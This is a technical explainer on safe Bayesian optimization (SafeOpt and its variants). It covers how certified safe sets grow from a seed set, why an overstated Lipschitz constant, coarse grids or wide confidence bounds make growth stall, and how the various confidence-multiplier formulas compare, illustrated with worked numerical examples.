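# Why certified safe sets stop growing during cautious exploration

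## How an agent certifies new options from old ones

Safe exploration is the part of machine learning that deals with learning by trial when some trials do harm. Choosing the settings of a spinal stimulator is a typical case. Surgeons can implant an array of electrodes over an injured spinal cord, and current between the electrodes makes the leg muscles contract, which helps reflexes and walking recover. Of the many possible combinations of electrodes, some help and others hurt the patient or set back rehabilitation, and nobody can tell beforehand which are which. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied this problem using records of the muscle activity that followed each of 351 stimulations, with 126 distinct electrode configurations, in rats with spinal injuries. They wanted an algorithm that finds a configuration with a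 strong response without ever trying one whose response falls below a fixed limit. Much of the later work on safe exploration builds on their algorithm, SafeOpt.

An agent chooses from a finite list of options, and an unknown safety function f gives each option x a value f(x). Trying x returns f(x) plus random noise. Every option the agent tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. In the original SafeOpt, f is also the reward to maximise. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) separated the two in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, because a robot controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. Their version, SafeOpt-MC, models the reward and each safety function separately, and an option must pass every safety test.

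Because f is unknown, someone must give the agent a seed set before its first trial. This is a small set of options considered safe based on prior knowledge. For a robot, it may be a controller that performs poorly but was stable in simulation. Starting from the seed set, the agent builds up the certified safe set, which contains every option that the data and assumptions so far show to be safe with high probability. The agent may try only options in the certified safe set, so the set can grow only through measurements made inside it.

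### From measurements to intervals

SafeOpt carries information from measured options to unmeasured ones by Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the values at two options go together. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 when the options coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With an average of zero before any data, and with measurements y₁, …, yₜ at options x₁, …, xₜ, the model's mean and variance at any option x are

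μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel values between the measured options, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them, σₙ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x), and each measurement reduces it, most of all near the measured option. The results y do not appear in the variance formula, so with a fixed kernel, a disappointing trial narrows the uncertainty exactly as much as a good one.

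The agent then draws an interval around the mean, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The lower end is the pessimistic bound ℓ(x), and the upper end is the optimistic bound u(x). The confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations between the mean and each bound. Sui and Berkenkamp both write this multiplier as √β.

In an invented example, the options are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on, the threshold h is 0, the seed set contains only option 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 2. One measurement at option 0 returns 1.5.

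| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.66 | −0.20 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 2.50 |

The mean stays well above the threshold all the way to option 1, but the pessimistic bound drops below the threshold between 0.5 and 0.75. The agent judges safety only by the pessimistic bound.

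The guarantee holds only if the true f lies inside its interval at every option in every round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that an ordinary standard deviation does not ensure this, because it measures uncertainty at one option at a time and treats f as the outcome of a random draw. In SafeOpt's setting, f is one fixed function and only the noise is random. There are formulas for a β large enough to cover all options and rounds, but Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most practical applications instead set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. That often voids the proof of safety, though the agent still behaves cautiously.

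### What the agent has to assume about f

If f could change by any amount between neighbouring options, no amount of data at one option would constrain its value at the other. SafeOpt rules out such jumps with two separate assumptions.

One is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change with distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the options. For altitude along a road, L is a limit on the gradient. If the road never climbs or falls by more than 10 centimetres per metre, a surveyor who measures an altitude of 50 metres at one spot knows that every point within 100 metres along the road lies at 40 metres or higher. In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of functions they drew at random from the Gaussian process.

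The other is a limit on the RKHS norm of f. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is roughly the family of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, each centred on some option xᵢ and multiplied by a weight αᵢ. The norm of such a sum is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and it measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. Functions that change more abruptly have larger norms. Suppose that f has to be +1 at one option and −1 at another. With the kernel above and three units between the options, weights of about +1.01 and −1.01 are enough, and the norm is 1.42. With only half a unit between them, the two copies of the kernel nearly cancel out, so the weights have to rise to +8.51 and −8.51, and the norm rises to 4.13.

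The agent uses L to infer that new options are safe from options it already knows are safe. The intervals are trustworthy because the formulas for β use the limit on the norm, and that limit can also replace L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) drops L and uses the fact that f cannot change between two options by more than its norm times a distance computed from the kernel. For options half a unit apart, that distance is 0.485, so a norm of 4.13 allows a change of 4.13 × 0.485 = 2.0, exactly the swing from +1 to −1.

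The norm is the harder of the two to supply. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) treats it as a severe limitation that no known method derives a limit on the norm from the kind of knowledge engineers usually have. Tokmak and colleagues show that the agent may run unsafe trials if the limit is too low and may stop exploring early if it is too high.

### One round of SafeOpt

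SafeOpt begins each round by updating the intervals. For each option, it uses the overlap of the newest interval with all earlier ones. The pessimistic bound can therefore only rise and the optimistic bound only fall, so an option that has entered the certified safe set never drops out. The overlap contains f(x) only if every interval does, so a single interval that excludes f(x) makes every later overlap exclude it too.

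Next comes certification. An option x′ joins the set if some already certified option x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The agent takes the worst plausible value at x, subtracts the largest drop that could occur on the way to x′, and checks that the result is at or above the threshold h. Before it has any data, SafeOpt assumes only that the seed options lie at h or above. Their worst plausible value is therefore h, and subtracting any drop from it gives a result below the threshold, so the agent must try a seed option first. In the invented example, with L = 2, the measurement at option 0 raises the worst plausible value there to 1.29. Option 0.5 passes, because 1.29 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.29. Option 0.75 fails, because 1.29 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.21. The certified safe set now contains options 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

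SafeOpt then identifies two kinds of certified options worth measuring. Expanders are those whose measurement could, on an optimistic view, certify a new option. Formally, x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the set. Possible maximisers are those that might still be the best, meaning that their optimistic bound is at least as high as the highest pessimistic bound in the set. In the example, all three options are both expanders and possible maximisers.

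Finally, the agent measures the listed option with the widest interval, which is 0.5, with a width of 1.91 compared with 1.06 and 0.40 for the others. If the trial returns 1.3, the interval at 0.5 shrinks to between 1.10 and 1.50. Since 1.10 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the agent can now certify 0.75 and 1, but not yet 1.25.

The certified set does not grow in every round. When measurements are noisier, the agent might have to repeat one several times before the pessimistic bound rises far enough to admit a new option. Sui and colleagues proved that if the assumptions hold, then with high probability no trial falls below h, and after a finite number of trials the agent can name an option whose value is within a chosen accuracy of the best in the reachable set. The reachable set contains every option that repeated safe steps from the seed set could certify at that accuracy.

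### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

The Gaussian process already provides a pessimistic bound for x′ itself, so the agent does not strictly need to use a neighbour's bound. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies x′ whenever ℓ(x′) ≥ h, and add that in practice one can rely on this test alone. In the table above, the direct test admits 0.5, whose pessimistic bound is 0.35, and rejects 0.75. It agrees with the Lipschitz test only because of the numbers in this example. With L = 3 instead of 2, the Lipschitz test would have stopped at 0.25, while the direct test would still have admitted 0.5 because it does not use L.

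Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the direct test for their experiments because they found L hard to specify, a wrong value makes the agent either too cautious or unsafe, and the kernel already encodes smoothness. The safety proof still holds, but it becomes difficult to prove that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely could. The more aggressive variant from Sui and colleagues also has a weaker theoretical limit on the number of trials, which grows with the whole list of options and not just with the reachable part.

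The direct test worked well on a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of its position controller with β = 2, over a range that deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights the algorithm tried no setting below the threshold. The first three trials lay close together around the starting point, and the steps then became longer. The researchers fixed the kernel's settings before the first flight and did not refit them, because a kernel fitted to data that the algorithm selects may produce intervals that miss the true function. One run on one machine is weak evidence for a probabilistic guarantee, but it shows that a constant β need not prevent growth.

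### Why both bounds are needed

The agent uses the pessimistic end of the interval to decide which options it may try, and the optimistic end to decide which of those are worth trying. It has to be cautious about what it may try because if it overrates an uncertified option and tries it, the patient suffers or the quadrotor crashes. Once an option is certified, the agent can be optimistic about what a measurement there might reveal, since overrating that loses only one trial.

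The search would stop if the agent also used the pessimistic bound to decide what to measure. Just before the second trial in the example, the pessimistic bound at option 0.5 was 0.35. With L = 2, that bound reaches only 0.18 further, less than the 0.25 to the next option, so by that bound a measurement there could not certify anything new. The optimistic bound of 2.27 reaches 1.13 further, so the agent took the measurement, and two more options became available.

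Ordinary methods are optimistic in both places. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always picks the option with the highest optimistic bound, whether or not it is safe. In one test, the options were films and the threshold was the average rating. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top mark, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. On the data from the injured rats, GP-UCB also crossed the threshold fairly quickly, while SafeOpt covered a large part of the reachable set.

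Some researchers deliberately certify with the optimistic bound. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that SafeOpt could not expand beyond its initial points on an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions. Their own method admits an option if it is near the best one so far and its optimistic bound clears the threshold. About 81 per cent of its trials on that problem were safe. By their analysis, the optimistic bound is permissible only where the required probability of safety for a single trial is below one half. They also used the method to tune a spinal stimulator for a paraplegic patient, with 504 trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles, and three settings counted as unsafe because they set off large leg movements, though without pain or injury. This record is far better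 than the theory guarantees, probably in good part because the clinicians had used their knowledge to narrow the range of settings beforehand. Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

### Origins and present use

The idea of restricting exploration to what is provably safe is older than SafeOpt. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents whose actions change the state they are in, such as a vehicle on Martian terrain. They defined a way of acting as safe if the agent could still get home with a chosen probability whenever someone called it back. They proved that deciding whether such a way of acting exists is computationally intractable in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration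 for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, wanted an accurate model of a machine, such as a combustion engine or gas turbine, rather than its best setting. They trained a Gaussian process to tell safe regions from unsafe ones. In the same year, Sui and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a trial doesn't affect which options are open afterwards, which allowed them to prove both safety and near-optimality within the reachable set.

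Engineers in robotics and control have used the method since 2016. Stenger and colleagues list quadrotors, rotary drives, pendulums and walking robots among the hardware tuned with SafeOpt and its variants, and Tokmak and colleagues tuned a real inverted pendulum in 2025. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) tuned the controller of a simulated Franka robot arm with a version that tolerates measurement noise with occasional extreme values. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) applies a related method in which the options are the forces that bring aircraft fuselage parts into shape and the safety function measures how close the material is to failure. Control theorists also grow a different kind of certified set, which contains the states from which a controller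 can return a system to its target.

In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) of Ericsson use SafeOpt-MC to set the tilt and beam width of mobile-network antennas, so far in simulation. The safety function counts the users who still receive an acceptable signal. A single trial on a live network can take up to a day, so growing the certified set slowly takes a lot of time. They also note that a small or badly placed seed set can leave the algorithm stuck at a local optimum. To address these problems, they start each antenna's model with about ten data points from the antenna that has behaved most like it.

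## The largest set that cautious expansion can certify

A small or badly placed seed set can limit which safe options an agent certifies, no matter how many trials it runs. SafeOpt certifies a new option only if it lies close to a certified option with enough safety margin, which is the amount by which the true safety value exceeds the threshold h. Repeating this step from the seed set can reach some safe options but never others. Sui and colleagues therefore define the set of options that a cautious agent could hope to certify, and they judge SafeOpt only by what it finds within that set.

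### The reachability operator

Suppose that the agent knows f at every option in a set S, with an error of at most ε. In one step it could certify every option x for which some x′ in S satisfies

f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

Sui and colleagues write R_ε(S) for S together with these new options and call R_ε the one-step reachability operator. The condition is SafeOpt's certification test with f(x′) − ε in place of the pessimistic bound. The agent does not know f, so it cannot compute R_ε(S), but a researcher who tests the algorithm on a known function can.

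Applying the operator to its own result gives everything within two steps of S, then three steps, and so on. On a finite list of options this growth has to end, and from the seed set S₀ it ends at the reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀). With several safety functions, as in the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, an option must pass the test for each function, though the proof for each may come from a different certified neighbour.

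SafeOpt is guaranteed, with high probability, to come within ε of the highest reward in the reachable set. That reward is its benchmark, so a better option that is safe but unreachable does not count against it. In synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues recorded how far each algorithm's best trial fell short of the best reachable value. The shortfall became negative for GP-UCB, which ignores safety, because it found better options outside the reachable set. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) saw the same with another unconstrained search method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

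### A worked example

The options lie on a line from 0 to 2, spaced 0.05 apart. The safety function is f(x) = 1 − x, the threshold h is 0, the seed is option 0, and the accuracy ε is 0.1. Every option up to 1 is safe. Since f falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance, the smallest correct value of L is 1.

From a certified option x, the agent can certify options up to (0.9 − x)/L further along. Only the right-hand end of the certified set matters here. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that on a line the certified set is an interval and its endpoints are the possible expanders.

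With L = 2, the first step extends the set from 0 to 0.45. The next step could cover (0.9 − 0.45)/2 = 0.225, and the farthest option within that distance is 0.20 away, so the set extends to 0.65. Further steps extend it to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. From 0.85 the agent could cover only 0.025, which is half the distance to the next option, so the set stops growing.

| L | End of the certified set after each step | Last certified option | Safe options left uncertified |
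|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.45 | 0.45 | 11 |
| 20 | no step possible | 0 | 20 |

An option can certify its neighbour on the grid only if its safety margin is at least ε plus L times the grid spacing. This threshold is 0.20 for L = 2, 0.60 for L = 10 and 1.10 for L = 20. The seed's margin is 1, so the agent with L = 20 never leaves the seed. Better measurements would not help, because L times the spacing is already 1.0 and the agent would have to know f(0) without any error.

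When f is also the reward, limited expansion doesn't reduce the best achievable reward, because the seed is already the best option. If the reward is instead x, which SafeOpt-MC permits, the best safe option earns 1, but the best reachable option earns 0.90, 0.85, 0.45 or 0, depending on L. SafeOpt fulfils its guarantee in all four cases because the benchmark also depends on L. Comparing a run only with that benchmark will therefore never reveal that L was too high.

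### What changes without a grid

If the agent can try any point on the line, each step closes a fraction 1/L of the distance between the end of the certified set and 0.9. After n steps the remaining distance is

0.9 × (1 − 1/L)ⁿ

With L = 1, the edge of the safe set reaches 0.9 in a single step. It passes 0.85 after 5 steps with L = 2, after 28 with L = 10 and after 57 with L = 20. The limit is 0.9 in every case, so L changes only how fast the set grows.

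On a continuous line, any margin greater than ε allows a further step. Raising L shortens the steps but never to zero. On a grid, a step shorter than the spacing doesn't reach the next point, so an overstated L can stop growth entirely instead of just slowing it. A finer grid recovers much of the loss. With L = 20 and a spacing of 0.01, the certified set ends at 0.71. The limit of 0.9 comes from ε, and only more accurate knowledge of f can move it.

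Refining the grid takes little computation in one dimension but much more in higher dimensions. Sui and colleagues used a 50 by 50 grid on the unit square for their synthetic tests. The same spacing in six dimensions would require more than 15 billion points. Fiedler and colleagues identify SafeOpt's reliance on a discrete search space as one of the main obstacles to using it in high dimensions. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* gets around this by searching along one line at a time.

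Some problems have no finer grid. If each option is a list of yes-or-no choices, such as which drugs to include in a combination, the smallest possible step is to change one choice. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, found that too high an estimate of L can then keep the safe region from growing beyond the options already tried. Their algorithm estimates L from data and inflates the estimate by up to a factor of ten while data are scarce. To prevent the safe region from stalling, they cap the estimate at the largest safety value measured so far, which always admits the neighbours of at least one tried option. On benchmark problems, their algorithm kept unsafe trials low, unlike the methods they compared it with. The cap still carries risk, because the data don't rule out that a single change could use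 up the whole safety margin.

### Why L is often too high

Stenger and colleagues note that finding an upper limit on the slope of an unknown function is not trivial, and a careful user will choose a limit that is too high rather than too low. If the limit were too low, such as L = 0.5 in the example, the agent would certify everything up to 1.80 in its first step, although f(1.80) is −0.8.

Even a correct L can be far too high for most of the options. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, so if a function falls gently near the seed and sharply somewhere else, expansion has to take short steps everywhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a single L for the reward and all the safety functions to keep the notation simple, though they point out that each function could have its own.

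Replacing L with a limit on the RKHS norm does not remove the problem. With the kernel from the earlier examples, the kernel distance between two options 0.05 apart is 0.04998, almost the same as the ordinary distance, so a norm limit of 20 would stop the agent at the seed just as L = 20 does. Tokmak and colleagues divide the options into smaller regions and estimate a separate norm for each. A local norm can be much lower than the global one, and the agent can also give each region its own grid, so this approach addresses both factors in the product of L and the spacing.

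An overstated L can slow growth even when the agent does not use it to certify anything. Bottero and colleagues tested a version of SafeOpt that certifies options by their own pessimistic bounds and uses L only to identify expanders. To find the best option, the agent had to cross a stretch where the safety function stayed barely above the threshold. The agent took longer to cross it when L was too low or too high. An overstated L makes the possible gain from a measurement look smaller than it is, so the agent can overlook the options it needs to measure.

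### Why the agent cannot get further

Sui and colleagues make a strong claim about the reachable set: no algorithm that can learn f only to within ε will ever be able to establish that an option outside it is safe. The case of L = 2 shows what the claim rests on. The certified set ends at 0.85, and option 0.90 is truly safe, with a margin of 0.10. The agent cannot certify it, for these reasons:

- It learns values only at certified options, so it has no measurement at 0.90.
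- It learns those values only to within 0.1. The true value at 0.85 is 0.15, but for all the agent knows it could be 0.05.
- Only L connects the two options. With L = 2, f could fall by another 0.10 on the way, which would put option 0.90 at −0.05.
- The seed set is fixed. Nobody gives the agent a second safe starting point near 0.90.
- It cannot interrupt a trial. If it tried 0.90 and the option was unsafe, the harm would be done.

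The general argument constructs a function that respects L and agrees with everything the agent knows. This function is ε below the true f at every certified option, and outside the certified set it falls as steeply as L allows. When the operator can add no more options, the function lies below h at every uncertified option, so a rule that certified any of them would be unsafe if this function were the true one. The argument applies to every algorithm with the same knowledge, however it chooses its measurements.

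An agent whose error is smaller than ε, through luck or extra measurements, can get beyond R̄_ε(S₀). But Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified set never leaves R̄₀(S₀), the set an agent could reach if it knew f perfectly at every certified option. With L = 2, that set ends at 0.95, so an agent that has filled the reachable set at accuracy 0.1 ends somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95.

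### Which premises can be dropped

More measurements reduce ε, and noise-free ones reduce it to zero. This can add only the options that are in R̄₀(S₀) but not in R̄_ε(S₀). In the example with L = 10, setting ε to zero would move the last certified option only from 0.45 to 0.55, because the grid and the overstated L would still prevent further expansion.

The premise that only L connects the options is easier to challenge, because the direct test uses an option's own pessimistic bound and doesn't need L. The direct test lacked a proof of full exploration, which Bottero and colleagues supplied for their own algorithm by changing the definition of the reachable set. They consider all Gaussian-process models whose intervals contain the true function and, over the set S, extend at most ε either side of the mean. An option belongs to their R_ε(S) if every one of these models would certify it directly.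 They prove that an agent which always takes the measurement most informative about the safety of other options will, with high probability, certify the whole of the resulting reachable set. The theorem requires a finite list of options and a correct kernel. Its target is also modest, because every model must certify an option for it to count, and the agent's actual model may certify more than the most cautious of them.

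A larger seed set can come from experience in similar conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a quadrotor to fly in a circle at 1 metre per second, then used the data to find settings that were already certifiable at somewhat higher speeds. They repeated this, using data from each speed to find safe starting points for the next, up to 1.8 metres per second. Castell Blasco and Bouton apply the same idea when they start an antenna's model with data from another antenna.

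An agent can try settings it has not certified if it can interrupt a trial and switch to a backup policy, which is a controller known to be safe from the current state. *GoSafe* (2021) defines a wider reachability operator for this case and proves convergence to the best option in the larger set, which can include safe regions separated from the seed by unsafe ones. Some methods certify the states from which a controller can recover. These methods have their own reachable set, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists Lipschitz bounds and discretisation among the causes of their conservatism too.

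The remaining premise is that the agent measures only certified options. Wei and colleagues dropped this premise and admitted options by their optimistic bound, so they could no longer guarantee that each trial is safe with high probability.

### Why SafeOpt fills the reachable set

Proving that SafeOpt reaches the limit on what any agent can certify takes a separate argument. The argument starts with a stretch of trials during which the certified set does not grow. Each option's new interval lies inside its previous one, so the list of expanders and possible maximisers can only shrink during this stretch. The agent keeps measuring the option on that list with the widest interval.

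Berkenkamp and colleagues show that the width of that interval is at most

β √(Cγ/n)

where n is the number of trials since the set last grew, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and γ is the most information about f that the measurements so far could have provided. For many common kernels, γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, because later measurements largely repeat what earlier ones have revealed. After enough trials, every interval on the list is therefore no wider than ε.

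Suppose the agent has still not certified some option in the reachable set at this point. Then at least one uncertified option must be one step from the certified set. Otherwise, the operator would add nothing to the certified set, and since that set contains the seed, no chain of steps from the seed could leave it.

In the example with L = 2, suppose the certified set ends at 0.45 and option 0.65 is one step away. The true value at 0.45 is 0.55, and the optimistic bound is at least as high. Subtracting the largest possible drop, 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, leaves at least 0.15, which is above the threshold, so option 0.45 is an expander and its interval is at most 0.1 wide. The pessimistic bound is therefore at least 0.45. Since 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 is also above the threshold, the agent must certify 0.65, and the set grows. Once the intervals are narrow enough, the set must either grow or already contain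 everything reachable.

Each time the certified set grows, it gains at least one option, and it always stays within R̄₀(S₀), so it can grow only finitely many times. With L = 2, R̄₀(S₀) contains 20 options, including the seed, so the set can grow at most 19 times. A similar argument about the possible maximisers shows that the recommended option is within ε of the best reachable one. The counting argument requires a finite list of options, because on a continuous line with L = 2 the set could keep growing forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

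The proof also requires the intervals to keep shrinking even though β rises as data accumulate. In their work on noise models, Tokmak and colleagues note that their version is certain to finish in finite time only if β grows no faster than the square root of the number of trials. They observed that β stayed within this limit for the simulated Franka arm but did not prove that it does in general, and they say that one can construct noise for which it grows faster.

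### A plateau and two kinds of stall

From outside, every pause in growth looks alike, but the proof separates three situations that call for different responses.

A plateau is a temporary stretch in which the set does not grow while evidence accumulates. Take L = 2 and a certified set that ends at 0.80. The agent can certify 0.85 once the pessimistic bound at 0.80 reaches 0.10. If the interval there runs from 0.04 to 0.40, the agent cannot certify 0.85 yet. The true value is 0.20, so the bound is certain to reach 0.10 once measurements narrow the interval to a width of 0.1. Sui and colleagues describe the whole run of SafeOpt as a sequence of such stages, and the right response to each is to keep measuring.

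Expansion stalls at the reachable limit when it has certified every option it can reach, even though other safe options remain uncertified. With L = 20, the example begins in this state. More trials won't help then, only a change to one of the premises, such as a lower L, a finer grid or another seed. For a given L and grid, the position of the limit depends on ε. At 0.85 with L = 2, an interval 0.1 wide may not be enough to certify the next option, but one 0.05 wide always is. If 0.1 is not enough, expansion is on a plateau for a user who is willing to narrow the interval to 0.05, and has stalled for one who is not.

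A stall short of the limit occurs when the certified set stops growing, either permanently or until the sampling budget runs out, although the agent could still certify more at the chosen accuracy. For example, suppose an agent with L = 2 has a certified set that ends at 0.65 and spends its last trials elsewhere. It has stalled short of the limit, because learning f(0.65) to within 0.1 would have certified 0.75. The cause is the width of the bounds or the choice of measurements, so the premises don't need to change.

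The agent can partly tell these situations apart. If no expanders remain, no measurement could certify anything new even on an optimistic view, and the set has reached its final limit. If expanders remain but no expander or possible maximiser has an interval wider than ε, the agent has certified everything reachable at that accuracy. Sui and colleagues suggest this condition as a stopping rule. SafeOpt does not otherwise use ε, so the user can choose it during the run. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the comparison beyond a single step. It applies the expansion operator repeatedly to two sets, one using the pessimistic bounds and the other the optimistic ones, until neither set grows. The difference between the two sets contains all the options that further measurements might still certify.

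Both checks depend on the accuracy of L and the intervals. If L is overstated, the agent may correctly report that nothing reachable is left even though most of the safe options are unreachable. If expanders with wide intervals remain, the agent cannot tell whether it is on a plateau or has stalled short of the limit, because that depends on how quickly the intervals will shrink and how many trials it has left.

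## When the confidence bounds are too wide for the set to grow

Whether a pause in growth is a plateau or a stall depends on how many more trials the agent needs to narrow its intervals. Suppose that it measures an option at the edge of its certified set n times, with noise of standard deviation s. The average of the results then has a standard deviation of s/√n, and the Gaussian process arrives at almost the same figure. The pessimistic bound therefore lies about β·s/√n below the average. To certify the next option, the agent needs a pessimistic bound that exceeds the threshold by at least L times the distance. If the average happens to equal the true value, the condition is

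β·s/√n ≤ m, with m = safety margin − L × spacing

Here m is the part of the safety margin that remains after the largest possible drop. Solving for n gives

n ≥ (β·s/m)²

The number of trials needed grows with the square of the confidence multiplier β. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − x, L is 2 and the options are 0.05 apart, so each step to the next option uses up 0.10 of the margin. At option 0.80 the margin is 0.20, so the step leaves m = 0.10. With noise of 0.1, an agent with β = 2 needs 4 trials there and an agent with β = 10 needs 100.

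| End of the certified set | Safety margin | Remaining margin m | Trials with β = 2 | Trials with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 16 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The choice of β hardly matters far from the boundary of the truly safe region, but near the boundary the cautious agent would need more trials than most experiments allow. Berkenkamp and colleagues had 30 flights for their quadrotor. With 30 trials, the agent with β = 10 would stall at 0.75 or earlier, because the step from 0.75 to 0.80 alone takes 45 trials.

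These counts assume that the measured average equals the true value. The average can be as much as β·s/√n too low even when the interval is valid, so guaranteeing growth takes four times as many trials, or 16 and 400 at option 0.80. But the agent also learns from trials at neighbouring options. With the kernel from the earlier examples, a trial 0.05 away is almost as informative as one at the option itself, so the agent does not start from nothing after each step.

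With the Lipschitz test, repeated measurement eventually lets the set grow as long as m is positive. The direct test, which certifies an option by its own pessimistic bound, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the options are 0.25 apart, the only seed is at 0, and the agent has measured the seed so often that it knows the value there to be exactly 1.5. The model's mean at option 0.25 is then 1.45, but its standard deviation there stays at 0.246 however many more times the agent measures the seed. With a threshold of 0, any β above 5.9 puts the option's pessimistic bound below the threshold, so the agent never leaves the seed.

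### Where the multiplier comes from

The user first chooses δ, the accepted risk that some interval misses f. The formulas for β then combine the limit B on the RKHS norm with an allowance for noise. In most of them the allowance depends on the information gain, which measures how much a set of measurements reveals about f:

½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²)

K is again the table of kernel values between the measured options, det is the determinant, and γ is the largest gain that any choice of the same number of options could give. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise is 0.1, one measurement has a gain of 2.3. A hundred measurements of the same option have a gain of 4.6, the same as two measurements of unrelated options.

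Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, used the information gain to limit how much reward an optimistic agent loses while it learns. Sui and colleagues took their multiplier for SafeOpt from the same work:

β = √(2B² + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ))

For a norm limit of 1, an information gain of 5, round t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the noise term under the square root is about 223,100 and the norm term is 2, so the multiplier is about 472 standard deviations. With these bounds, an agent at option 0.80 would need more than 220,000 trials to take one step, even if the logarithm did not grow with t.

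Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound with far smaller constants:

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The noise must be no more prone to large errors than normally distributed noise with standard deviation R. With R = 0.1 and the other values as before, the noise term is 0.42. The multiplier is 1.4 for a norm of 1 and 10.4 for a norm of 10, so most of it now comes from the norm.

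Putting these multipliers straight into the trial count would be a mistake. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof requires the Gaussian process to assume a noise variance λ of at least 1, whatever the real noise is. In the example, the real variance is 0.01. An agent that assumes 1 gives much less weight to each measurement, so its standard deviation after n repeats is about 1/√n instead of 0.1/√n. At option 0.80, it would need 202 trials with a norm of 1 and about 10,900 with a norm of 10.

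Fiedler and colleagues instead use a formula that they derive from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. It works with a smaller λ, and it replaces the maximum information gain, which can be hard to compute, with a determinant that the agent can calculate from its own data:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

*Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) improves on this by combining the norm B and the noise term a into the multiplier √(B² + a²), which is always smaller than B + a. The table applies the rules to repeated trials at option 0.80, with λ = 0.01 for the last two.

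| Rule | β, norm 1 | β, norm 10 | Trials, norm 1 | Trials, norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 472 | 473 | over 220,000 | over 220,000 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.4 | 10.4 | 202 | about 10,900 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 4.7 | 14.0 | 23 | 196 |
| *Tighter Confidence Bounds* | 3.8 | 10.7 | 15 | 116 |

Better mathematics has reduced the number of trials needed for one step from hundreds of thousands to dozens. The number still needed depends mostly on B, which somebody has to supply. Recent work on safe control still takes B as given. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), for example, assumes a known limit on the norm for every component of the system's dynamics.

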